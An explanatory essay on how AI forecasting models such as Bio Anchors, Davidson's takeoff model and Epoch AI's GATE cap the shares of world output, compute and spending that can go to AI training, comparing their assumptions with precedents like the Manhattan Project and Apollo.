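# How much of the world's output, labour and computing power could go to AI research and training

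## The quantities being capped and the models that cap them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from computing power (compute). Developers make an AI model in a training run, a single continuous computation that adjusts the numbers inside the model until it does well on its training data. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, which are the basic additions and multiplications that chips perform. Better methods also improve models, and developing them takes research, which needs people and money.

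Spending on AI can grow faster than the economy for a while, but not forever. To forecast how capable AI could become, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of its output, chips and labour the world can devote to AI. Forecasters put caps in their models, which are upper bounds on the share of a resource that can go to a particular use. They cap the share of world output spent on compute, the share of compute used in one training run, and the labour and money that go into research.

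### Five factors that multiply

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the size of the largest training run as a product of the quality of the algorithms, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. He then splits the dollars into world spending on compute and the fraction of the world's compute that the run takes up. World spending is itself some share of gross world product (GWP), the market value of everything the world produces in a year. Put together, this gives:

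effective compute of the largest run = GWP × share of GWP spent on compute × FLOP per dollar × share of compute used in that run × algorithmic efficiency

"Effective compute" is the number of FLOP adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use them, relative to a base year. If a 2025 algorithm gets the same result as a 2020 algorithm with a tenth of the FLOP, each 2025 FLOP counts as ten 2020 FLOP.

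In an example with round numbers, GWP is $100 trillion and the world spends 0.1% of it, or $100 billion, on compute. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) bases its estimate of the FLOP a dollar buys on the Nvidia H100, an AI training chip that costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. This is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or roughly 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar. (Large clusters cost more because they also need cooling, power and networks.) At that rate, $100 billion buys 10^29 FLOP a year. If one run uses 5% of that, and algorithms are twice as efficient as in the base year, the run has an effective compute of 10^28 FLOP. The 0.1% and 5% shares are made up for the example.

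Doubling any one factor doubles the result, and doubling all five multiplies it by 32. The factors' growth rates add, so if GWP grows at 3% a year, FLOP per dollar at 25% and algorithmic efficiency at 30%, with both shares constant, effective compute grows at 58%. These are continuous rates, the g in e^(gt).

Unlike the other factors, the two shares cannot exceed 100%. In the example, the share of GWP could rise at most a thousandfold and the run's share of compute twentyfold. Together they could add a factor of 20,000, a little over four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The achievable increase is much smaller, because the world could not spend its whole output on chips and still produce food. GWP, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency have no such arithmetic ceiling, though physics presumably limits them too.

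If training runs grew partly because they used a growing share of the world's chips, that part of the trend cannot continue indefinitely, which matters to anyone extrapolating from it. Davidson made this point in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his work. He wrote that much recent progress had come from using a larger fraction of chips to train AI, and that this "can only go on for so long".

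Research effort does not appear in the identity under its own name. It works through FLOP per dollar, which chip designers improve, and through algorithmic efficiency. *GATE* gives both the same form, which for algorithms (software) is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

where the left side is the growth rate of software efficiency S, I is spending on software research, and θ sets the overall productivity of that research. With φ above zero, each further gain is harder to find than the one before. With λ below one, doubling the budget speeds progress up by less than double. Economists call models of this family semi-endogenous, and Davidson uses them as well. A cap on research inputs therefore acts on how fast the efficiencies improve, while a cap on either share in the identity limits the size of the run directly.

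### Flows, stocks and dollars

The identity is loose about time. Spending is a flow, so many dollars a year, whereas a training run draws on a stock, the chips that exist and still work. In *GATE* the link is

$$\dot Q = I_q H - \delta Q$$

Q is the stock in FLOP per year, I_q is the rate of investment in new chips, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of new hardware provides. δ is the rate at which the stock loses value through breakdown and obsolescence, which Epoch AI's researchers estimate at about 30% a year.

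If buyers spend a steady $100 billion a year and prices stay constant, the stock grows until its yearly loss equals yearly purchases, at about $333 billion. If purchases instead double every year, most of the stock is new, and it comes to about one year's purchases. The identity, which uses a year's spending in place of the stock, is therefore roughly right when purchases double every year, but it would understate the stock by a factor of about three if spending were flat.

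The amount of computing a training run uses also depends on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* considers runs of two to nine months. A run that used every chip in the world for six months would use half a year's worth of calculations, so "share of compute" has to mean a share of the calculations done over a stated period.

The two shares can therefore change at very different speeds. A government that triples its spending on chips has to wait for factories to make them, while a developer can reassign chips it already owns much faster. Reassigning chips is therefore central to the fastest scenarios in Davidson's post, in which AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year.

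A better chip design improves only the chips that people buy from then on, but a better algorithm makes the whole existing stock of chips more useful at once.

Spending that stays at a fixed share of GWP still grows in dollars as the economy grows. At a constant 0.1% of GWP, it doubles in about 23 years if the economy grows 3% a year. The effect is larger in models where AI itself speeds up growth. In Davidson's example, GWP growth rises from 3% to 7%, which adds four percentage points to the growth of spending on the largest run without changing any share. Spending can also reach a record in dollars while falling as a share of GWP.

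### What "maximum" can mean

People who argue about the most that the world could spend on AI are often arguing about different things.

The maximum may be physical. Chips turn electricity into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much of it without warming. *GATE* includes a ceiling of this kind, 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI's researchers calculated by multiplying the best theoretical efficiency of present-day chip technology by 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives in a year. Reaching it would take nearly seven million billion H100s, so this ceiling is almost irrelevant to the coming decade. The supply of power and chips sets nearer physical limits. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates the largest training run that each of these bottlenecks would allow, but does not settle whether developers would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it. Epoch AI's *How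 Big Could an AI Manhattan Project Get* also estimates what the hardware would permit, assuming ample money and political support.

Willingness to pay is how much governments or investors would give up for advanced AI, given what they expect from it and what else they want. Physics can't determine this amount, so the evidence comes from past behaviour, such as what countries spent on wars and large technical projects. If a single actor spends more than the estimated maximum, the estimate is wrong.

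Modellers enter some numbers because the program needs a value. They may have good reasons for choosing them, but they don't mean them as findings. Ajeya Cotra, whose model comes next, said that she had spent most of her time on how much compute advanced AI would need and relatively little on willingness to spend, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Davidson describes his own treatment of investment as "hacky assumptions". It would be a mistake to criticise such a number as a prediction or to cite it as an established result. It is more useful to change the number and see how much the forecast changes.

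In practice one cap can be a bit of everything: a guess at willingness to pay, rounded, and kept because it gave sensible results.

### Bio Anchors

Cotra's model, usually called Bio Anchors, is the oldest of the three that matter most here. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and published it as a work in progress that did not represent the organisation's view.

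The model has two parts. The first is a probability distribution for the compute that TAI would need with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based it on six biological comparisons, including the computation a brain performs over a lifetime of learning and the computation evolution performed, and it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The second part estimates how much compute will be affordable each year, based on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and how much a large actor would be willing to spend. TAI becomes affordable in the year when that amount reaches the amount needed.

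In Bio Anchors, Cotra sets the path of investment in advance, and nothing AI does along the way changes it. Spending on the largest run climbs for some years, then grows only about as fast as the economy. The model projects dollars spent on one run directly, so it combines the identity's two shares into one. Its headline forecast centred on the 2050s. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, concludes that the original date is no longer plausible.

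### The Full Takeoff Model and wake-up

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's work to ask how long it would take AI to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He calls this interval takeoff. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, coded the model, ran the simulations and launched a public version with *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

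The Full Takeoff Model has three core production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and AI. At every step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the fraction of tasks that AI can perform. It then assigns those tasks to AI in all three areas and recalculates output and progress. Partial automation therefore speeds up the research that leads to full automation, a feedback loop that Bio Anchors lacks.

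Davidson assumes that spending on AI speeds up after an event he calls wake-up, when investors and governments grasp what AI could be worth. He sets wake-up at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Until then, spending grows at roughly its historical pace. Afterwards, the human labour and capital in hardware research, for instance, grow by about 17% a year instead of about 4%, doubling every four years. The shares keep growing until they hit their caps.

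Wake-up determines when fast growth begins, and the cap determines the level at which it ends. A share that doubles every year rises tenfold in about 3.3 years, so a cap ten times higher allows only about 3.3 more years of growth. A wake-up that comes five years earlier can therefore matter more than the cap. The cap makes no difference if AI reaches the capability in question before spending reaches the cap.

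The model's main weakness is that it doesn't represent anyone's decisions. Davidson mentions two possible sources of large investment, AI companies reinvesting their revenue and outsiders attracted by impressive demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. A single wake-up date is also a simplification. Some investors will see the potential years before others, and their earlier spending would make the increase more gradual.

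Davidson's team ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a range. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives a median date of 2045 for AGI and a median takeoff of 3.6 years in the runs where AGI arrives before 2100. Davidson uses "AGI" to mean AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. His own summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years. Both pairs of figures are 2023 results from one set of assumptions, not current forecasts.

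### GATE

Epoch AI published GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025 to study how AI automation would affect the world economy. Its structure broadly resembles that of Davidson's model. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into output, part of which pays for more investment.

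The difference is who chooses the investment. *GATE* has an imaginary planner who divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital to maximise the value of people's consumption over all future years. The planner cannot spend more than total output, but no other cap on the share is necessary. Investment is limited because consumption today counts for more than consumption later, chips wear out quickly, and expanding the stock rapidly is disproportionately expensive. Those costs rise more than quadratically, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build.

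This answers the complaint about Davidson's rules but relies on extreme assumptions. The planner in the basic version knows from the start exactly how much compute full automation will take, so there is no wake-up. The planner also counts every benefit to society, including those that no investor could collect. Epoch AI's researchers added two optional features to make these assumptions less extreme. One lets the planner be unsure how far automation will go and learn along the way, and the other makes research look less rewarding than it is. Both tend to lower investment.

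GATE shows what it would be worth spending under its assumptions, which may be far from what companies and governments will spend. Epoch AI cautions in the model's documentation that the results are conditional, are not its own forecasts, and are more reliable for the general course of events than for specific quantities. Users can run GATE without caps, but they have to supply a discount rate, the added cost of moving quickly, and a view of what investors believe. The share of output that goes to compute depends on all three.

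## The share of world output spent on computing power

After wake-up, Davidson lets world spending on compute grow until it reaches 10% of GWP, or about $10 trillion a year. His *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of his 2023 work, puts the semiconductor industry's total revenue at about $550 billion, so reaching the cap would take roughly an eighteenfold rise. He expects spending to grow at 22% a year, which is his guess at how fast the industry could expand production if funding were unlimited. At that rate, spending would take 13 years to reach the cap even if GWP didn't grow. He notes in a footnote that AGI usually arrives in his model before then.

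### The argument for 10%

Davidson starts from wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. He reasons that when AI does what human brains do now, the world might spend a comparable share of GDP on renting the chips that AI runs on. He then lowers the figure to 10%, because running AI systems has costs besides chips and because the world may pay less for AI than it now pays in wages. That could happen, for example, if production runs short of the inputs it needs other than thinking.

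Davidson seems to have lowered the cap from 30% without updating every passage that depends on it. Straight after introducing the cap, he asks "Why 30%?", and a footnote about training runs still relies on the assumption that the world might eventually spend 30% of GWP on FLOP. His passage on hardware research also has semiconductor revenue rising towards $30 trillion.

The slip is harmless, but the wage argument is equally plausible with either number, which suggests that it doesn't determine the number. Halving the wage share gives 30%, and dividing it by six gives 10%. Davidson doesn't estimate the deductions separately, and neither figure requires obviously unreasonable assumptions. Chips would get 10% of output if they made up two-thirds of the cost of running AI and the world paid a quarter as much for AI as it pays in wages. They would get 30% if those fractions were three-quarters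 and two-thirds.

The wage share used as the starting point is also uncertain, though less so. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson says labour gets about half of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total pay at about $50 trillion, around 45% of the $110 trillion GWP that GATE starts from. Potlogea and Ho both worked on GATE. Dividing 45% by six gives 7.5%, so the choice of wage share matters much less than the size of the deductions.

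Rent also differs from spending. Wages correspond to what users pay to rent chips, whereas the cap applies to what the world spends on new ones. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, as in GATE, and their owners want a 10% return, annual rent, excluding electricity, is 40% of the value of the stock. Keeping the stock constant takes purchases worth 30% of its value, which the rent covers. If the stock is growing at 22% a year, purchases come to 52% and exceed the rent, so investors have to put in new money. The wage argument therefore fits a mature industry better than an expanding one, where spending on chips can exceed what the chips currently earn.

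Davidson also simplifies by treating dollars spent on compute as a number of chips, ignoring the effect of demand on chip prices. Buyers could bid up prices and end up spending 10% of GWP on far fewer chips than this assumes.

### Whether chips would inherit the wage share

A wage bill is the price of labour times the quantity, and AI would change both. Davidson estimates that when he wrote, it already cost about $10 an hour to run as much computation as a human brain performs. An Nvidia A100, then a standard AI chip, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 FLOP a second, a tenth of a common estimate for the brain. He expects the price to fall further. If chip makers can keep up with demand, competition will push rents down towards the cost of making and running chips, however valuable the work is. Otherwise, chip owners can charge close to the wages of the people their chips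 replace. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that strong demand could push chip prices back up somewhat.

How large a share AI labour gets when there is a lot of it depends on how well it can stand in for everything else that production needs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is exactly one, each input's share of output stays constant no matter how abundant the input becomes. GATE combines labour and capital in this way. With its default settings, output is

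$$Y = T^{0.65} K^{0.35}$$

where T is human and AI labour together and K is capital other than compute. If every input earns what its last unit adds to output, labour gets 65% forever, and once AI does nearly all the work, the owners of AI get nearly all of that 65%. This is Davidson's wage premise written as an equation. GATE assumes it and doesn't derive it from anything.

Davidson's own growth model is less favourable to the premise. Holding machinery and technology fixed, he says, an infinite amount of cognitive labour would increase GDP only about fourfold. A much simpler formula than his has the same property:

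$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{-1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2} K^{-1/2}\right)^{-2}$$

Here L is cognitive labour, K is everything else, and both start at 1. The table shows a $100 trillion economy in which L increases while K stays the same. Each unit of an input again earns what the last unit adds to output.

| Cognitive labour (start = 1) | World output | Share paid for cognitive labour | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
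| 1 | $100 trillion | 50% | $50 trillion |
| 10 | $231 trillion | 24% | $55 trillion |
| 100 | $331 trillion | 9% | $30 trillion |
| 1,000 | $376 trillion | 3% | $12 trillion |

The first tenfold increase barely changes the total bill, and later ones shrink it. In this example the share is 24% after a tenfold increase in cognitive labour and near 10% after a hundredfold increase. Davidson's lower cap of 10% therefore looks reasonable for the later stage, but it isn't a maximum. The share depends only on the ratio of cognitive labour (L) to machines, buildings and the rest (K). If K grew tenfold while L grew a hundredfold, the share would be 24% again. So the wage premise holds up best if AI also speeds up the construction of everything else, and worst if the world gets billions of AI workers but about the same number of factories.

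Some wages also pay for physical work, which chips can't do alone. Davidson counts a plumber's thinking as cognitive work, including second-by-second decisions about what to do next, but not the handling of the pipes. A machine that replaced the plumber entirely would need a body, and whoever made it would receive part of the plumber's former wage. *GATE* leaves this out by assuming that AI without robots can replace people perfectly in every task. Epoch AI gives this assumption as one reason for some of the model's unrealistic results.

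### When AI does only a fifth of the work

Davidson's argument is about a world where AI already does much of what brains do, but in his model spending starts to accelerate when AI can readily perform 6% of tasks. A rough calculation shows that AI might earn little at an early stage.

Suppose AI does 20% of cognitive tasks at a tenth of what people charged for them. In a $100 trillion economy where half of output goes to wages and all paid work counts as cognitive, those tasks used to cost $10 trillion. AI does them for $1 trillion, or 1% of output. If three-quarters of that is chip rent, $750 billion goes to renting chips. Spending on AI for these tasks would reach 10% of output only if AI cost as much as the people it replaced, and employers would then have little reason to use it.

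This assumes that employers buy the same amount of the automated work as before, but at a tenth of the price they would buy more. GATE's default for how easily tasks replace one another implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. At that elasticity, AI would do about as much work as the entire human workforce and account for about 9% of all payments for labour, or 4.6% of output. The bill in this example is therefore between 1% and 5% of output, well under the cap.

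Most of the benefit would go to users. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would raise GDP by about 25%, or $20 trillion, because people could concentrate on the remaining 80%. He thinks this might be double the true figure because it leaves out physical work, or half of it because it leaves out AI's better performance. Even the low end, about $10 trillion, is roughly three times the most that chips would earn in the example.

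Investors can spend more on AI in a given year than it earns that year, because they buy chips for the income they expect later. Their spending before AI can do most work therefore depends mainly on how much income they expect and how long they are willing to wait for it, and the wage argument doesn't help estimate either.

### Optimal investment in GATE

GATE makes both explicit. Its planner maximises

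$$\int_0^\infty u(c)\, e^{(g_L-\beta)t}\, dt, \qquad u(c) = \frac{1 - c^{1-\eta}}{\eta - 1}$$

where c is consumption per person, u(c) is the value the planner puts on it, and g_L is population growth. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI sets β, the rate at which the planner discounts future wellbeing, at 5% a year. The parameter η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At its default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only about 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

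Both parameters reduce investment. A standard result for objectives of this kind is that an investment must return at least β + ηg a year to be worthwhile, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The required return rises from about 8% when consumption per person grows at 2% a year to 34% when it grows at 20%, because there is less point in saving for people who will soon be far richer.

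The difference is large when the reward is distant. Suppose full automation would be worth $50 trillion a year, roughly the world's current pay, and is ten years away. Bringing it forward by a year would be worth about $22 trillion today at a rate of 8%, but less than $2 trillion at 34%. (Automation in GATE also multiplies output, so the prize there is bigger than in this example.)

The planner also pays extra for speed. To install chips that would normally cost I_q, it has to spend

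$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(\frac{a I_q H}{Q} + 1\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

where Q is again the stock of compute and H the compute per dollar of hardware, χ is 4 and a is two years. Replacing the 30% of the stock that wears out each year costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips in a year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, and adding twice as many costs 39 times. Epoch AI based the two years on data from 635 chip-factory projects. The exponent of 4 is a judgement: Epoch AI's researchers use 2 for ordinary capital, thought that chips must be much harder to scale up, and chose a number between 3 and 5.

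Epoch AI says two other groups of parameters are probably the most important in the model. One sets how much compute automation takes. Full automation requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure from Bio Anchors, while the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25. The gap is almost 11 orders of magnitude, and most of the gains in automation come in the last 55% of it. The other group sets the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative effort on hardware eventually yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling on software yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

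With the model's default settings, Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI gave a figure of 20% when it announced *GATE* three months earlier, and called it unrealistic. The optimal investment is about 125 times actual spending on compute in 2024, which was around $200 billion by the estimate that Epoch AI uses to start the model. Even if actual spending had quintupled since then, it would be under 1% of world output.

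In GATE, spending 24% of world output buys far fewer chips than the same money would at normal prices. If the existing stock were worth $300 billion and all $25 trillion went into expanding it, the adjustment-cost equation implies that the planner would get chips normally worth about $600 billion, at some forty times the usual cost. This overstates the premium, because the planner also spends money on research, but a good part of the budget evidently pays for expanding the stock quickly. Converting the 24% share into compute at today's FLOP per dollar would therefore give far too high a figure.

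Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the investment share using the model's optional features. Making research look less rewarding barely changed investment in 2025. They then had the planner give even odds that AI would never be able to automate more than 30% of tasks. The planner learns the truth only when automation passes 30%, which adds something like Davidson's wake-up. With both features on, investment fell to about 15% of GWP, still above Davidson's cap.

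GATE's double-digit shares and Davidson's 10% describe spending at different stages, so GATE's shares neither support nor refute his figure. GATE's planner spends early, before AI produces much, because the model assumes the planner knows, or thinks it very likely, that AI will later produce much more. Davidson's 10% is the level at which spending stops rising after years of growth, and he justifies it by what AI would earn at that point. The two models also share inputs. Epoch AI took GATE's returns to hardware research from Davidson, and both models rely on Cotra for the amount of compute that full automation needs.

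### Objections to GATE's result

Potlogea and Ho say they are unsure why real investment is so much lower than in GATE. They list possible reasons, including future regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and investors' habit of following one another. They add that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, but still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

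The model's optimum of $25 trillion is weak evidence. It is more than a hundred times what people choose to invest with their own money, and an error in the model explains that gap at least as well as an error by the investors. The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Both figures come from the same solution, so it's hard to reject one and keep the other.

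The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Their main complaint is that Epoch AI simply posits how compute translates into automation. The planner in GATE bases its investment on this relationship, so if the assumed curve is wrong, the optimal investment is wrong as well. They also object that GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, which makes trimming a hedge and driving a bus as substitutable as washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin gives the transcript of their own podcast as an example of a task with little value. Software now produces it almost unaided, but without the software they probably wouldn't have had a transcript, so automating the task saved very little labour.

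Benzell was also puzzled by the assumption that AI has already automated 10% of tasks at the start. Epoch AI's documentation explains that the model needs some compute in use from the beginning, and that Epoch's researchers chose the fraction to match the share of GWP that goes to running AI. The 10% is therefore a starting value for the simulation rather than a measurement of the labour market.

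Much of the disagreement is about how much AI will add to output. Potlogea and Ho mention the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. If the same were true of the whole world, AI would add at most about $2 trillion a year by the end of the decade, and no sensible planner would spend $25 trillion in one year for that. GATE's planner spends that much because it is certain, or at least thinks there is a 50% chance, that AI will eventually do every job. This belief matters much more than discounting and adjustment costs.

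Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. Ben Golub, an economist, admired the model and recommended publication, but he thought several of its predictions might be fragile. The model fixes how much AI and people complement each other, but he thinks this will change as AI improves. AI that starts by assisting experienced staff could later replace or supervise them. He also called some assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

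The *GATE* paper explains that using a planner avoids arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. But actual investors ignore some harms and benefits that a planner would count, and Golub stressed that this can lead them to invest too little or too much. Developers can't collect all the benefits of their research, which reduces investment. They also don't bear all the harm from dangers such as new weapons or loss of control, so society might prefer them to invest less. And where the winner takes most of a market, firms may overinvest in the hope of becoming the monopolist. GATE's optional feature for research covers only the first of these effects. The planner's optimum is therefore not an upper bound on spending, since a race between companies or governments could in principle push spending above it.

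Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a very different verdict in the other review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE handled the reinvestment of AI's earnings in chip factories better than earlier models did. But he said it made "fatal assumptions" on the questions he considers most important, which amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. They include how much better AI gets at research as developers train it with more compute, and whether it could greatly speed up the building of chip factories or even bypass the existing supply chain. When he ran the model on its website, the 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He also objected that the model lacked a separate allocation of compute to research experiments.

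Greenblatt's objections don't imply that the compute share should be higher. If AI made chip factories quick to build, adjustment costs would fall and a given amount of compute would cost less, though the planner might then want more of it. If AI mainly improved its own software, capabilities could rise quickly with hardly any extra spending on chips. A world where AI progresses faster than it does in GATE could well spend a smaller share of its output on compute by the time it reaches full automation.

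Potlogea and Ho answered critics of both kinds in June 2025, without naming the reviewers. They accepted that GATE leaves out robots, slow adoption and market power, which would make it too optimistic, and that it leaves out advances in other technologies and rapid self-improvement of AI software, which would make it too cautious. They concluded that neither confident sceptics nor confident enthusiasts about explosive growth have a good case. That is a reasonable position on growth, but it doesn't make the investment figure reliable, because errors in opposite directions needn't cancel out. They also acknowledged that in GATE, AI software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% in that year. GATE therefore can't show how much the world would spend on chips if software improved much faster than the economy grew, which Greenblatt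 thinks possible.

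## The largest single training run

Cotra caps the cost of a single training run at 1% of US GDP. Davidson instead caps its share of the world's compute at 10%, so his limit in dollars depends on how much the world is spending on compute at the time.

### Cotra's 1% of US GDP

Cotra extended the historical trend in the cost of the largest training runs to reach $1 billion in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long summary of her report, points out that investors had founded all of OpenAI with $1 billion, so the figure already looked high for a single run. After 2025, she assumed spending would double only every two years, passing $100 billion per run by 2040, until a run cost 1% of US GDP. From then on, spending would grow 3% a year. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a slightly slower version of her path, with spending doubling every 2.5 years.

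US GDP is now about $30 trillion, so the cap is about $300 billion. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach the cap in about 2043 on the faster path and 2048 on the slower one. The cap therefore affected Cotra's headline forecast, which centred on the 2050s, but on either path it would not affect a forecast of transformative AI before 2040.

Cotra based the 1% on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She considered using a share of world output instead, since the companies likely to build such a system sell to the whole world. That would raise the cap about fourfold, or two doublings, which take four years on her path. She kept to national GDP because she had more precedents for it. She also thought she would have chosen a lower percentage for world output, because coordination would probably be weaker across the world than within a group the size of a nation.

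Cotra recognised that a better method would be to estimate how much value transformative AI would create, how much of it the developer could keep and how large the biggest firms will be, and then work out what a rational firm would invest. She guessed that real firms would spend less than this, because they can raise only limited capital.

She shortened her forecast in 2022 mainly because she lowered the bar for transformative AI, having come to think that automating most machine-learning research would be enough. She still expected spending to level off. If the boom didn't lead to transformative AI, she said, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training by the 2040s or 2050s and would find it hard to keep increasing that quickly. She said this informally, but it implies that growth would slow while spending was still well below 1% of US GDP.

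### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Cotra's 1% is about two and a half times that. Astral Codex Ten gives 0.5% for the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI gives 0.8% for the peak of the Apollo years, but that counts all of NASA. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so the Congressional Research Service's figures would put the whole agency at about 0.6%.

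A training run's cost is a total, though, so it is fairer to compare it with the projects' total costs. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP in 1966, GDP that year was about $750 billion, and Apollo's total cost was about 2.6% of it. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or 0.9% of GDP. After inflation, that cost is close to the Congressional Research Service's figure for the whole project, $22 billion in 2008 dollars, so Tunguz seems to have divided the total cost by a single year's GDP. His 0.7% for Apollo can't be a total, because it is based on $59 billion, which is far less than the whole programme cost after adjusting for inflation.

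| | Peak year, share of US GDP | Total cost at the time | Total as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 0.4% | $2.2 billion | about 0.9% (1945) |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 0.4% | $19.4 billion | about 2.6% (1966) |

Cotra's cap is about equal to the total cost of the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP. But the two projects' totals include all their work, even work that failed, while a training run is only one part of developing a model. If, for illustration, the final run took a fifth of a developer's budget, a run at the cap would imply a project costing 5% of GDP, well above both precedents.

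The precedents also may not show the most that the US would have paid. Both projects succeeded, so 0.4% may just be what they needed. Tunguz puts US spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP in 1944, which suggests that a government can spend far more than 1% when it believes the country's survival is at stake.

The government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, and neither had to make money. The first estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was about $148 million, a fifteenth of the final figure, and congressional leaders approved its funding in 1944 knowing almost nothing about it. A private developer couldn't raise $300 billion from investors on those terms. But it could hope to earn the money back, and if investors believed it would, the size of two government projects that earned no revenue would be no reason for them to limit spending to 1%.

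### Davidson's 10% of the world's compute

Davidson thinks 10% of a year's worldwide compute is a realistic maximum for one run. A developer could reach it with 30% of the world's chips for four months. He calls this "somewhat aggressive", but expects strong economic incentives to combine chips for big runs. He also expects online learning, in which a model keeps training while people use it, to play a significant part.

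With world spending on compute at his cap of 10% of GWP, a run that uses a tenth of the compute costs about 1% of GWP. His older cap of 30% gives 3%. He puts Cotra's cap at 0.25% of GWP, taking the US to be a quarter of the world economy. (It is now nearer 28%, which makes little difference.)

| Cap on one run | Share of GWP | Cost with GWP at $110 trillion | Compared with Cotra's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
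| Cotra: 1% of US GDP | 0.25% | $275 billion | – |
| Davidson: 10% of 10% | 1% | $1.1 trillion | 4 times, or 0.6 orders of magnitude |
| Davidson, older version: 10% of 30% | 3% | $3.3 trillion | 12 times, or 1.1 orders of magnitude |

Applying Cotra's 1% to world output instead of US output would account for exactly the current difference. Davidson defends the higher number by arguing that a run of this size would take place in a world where AI already generates tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI generated $20 trillion a year, a $1.1 trillion run would take between 5% and 6% of it. Cotra's cap is for an actor paying before transformative AI exists.

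Multiplying the two percentages treats a tenth of the year's chip purchases as the cost of the run, although the run uses the whole stock of chips, old and new. The error is small. With the depreciation, return and growth rates from the previous section, buying chips worth 10% of GWP each year would support a stock worth about 19% of GWP. Renting that stock for a year would cost 7.7% of GWP, and a tenth of that is about 0.8%, compared with 1% from multiplying the percentages.

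Counting the cost of buying the chips for a run, rather than renting them, makes a much bigger difference. In Epoch AI's scenario for an American "AI Manhattan Project", the government invests $244 billion a year for three years and spends 80% of it on hardware. That buys $586 billion of chips, equal to 1.9% of US GDP and nearly twice Cotra's cap. But the training run lasts only 100 days, and renting the same chips for that long at 40% of their value a year would cost about $64 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. The two costs differ by a factor of nine, almost as much as the highest and lowest caps in the table. A government that starts from nothing has to buy the chips, while a company that will later use them to serve customers can reasonably charge only a small part of their price to the run.

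### How much room is left

The further the largest run is below 10% of the world's compute, the more a developer can scale up without waiting for new chips. To estimate how much, Davidson commissioned Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, to work out how much computation the world's chips could do. Lohn spent about ten hours estimating annual production, and Davidson assumed that the stock was twice that. He compared this with the largest publicly known run as of July 2022, which he believed was the training of Google's language model PaLM, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

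| Chips counted | FLOP a year | 10% of that | Multiple of PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate graphics processors (GPUs) | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^27 | 1,000 |
| All GPUs, including those built into laptops | 4 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^27 | 2,000 |
| All GPUs plus ordinary processors, including those in phones | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^28 | 10,000 |

This gives three to four orders of magnitude, though Davidson warns that the estimates of the stock could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The upper end isn't very realistic, because no developer could take over the world's phones for a training run.

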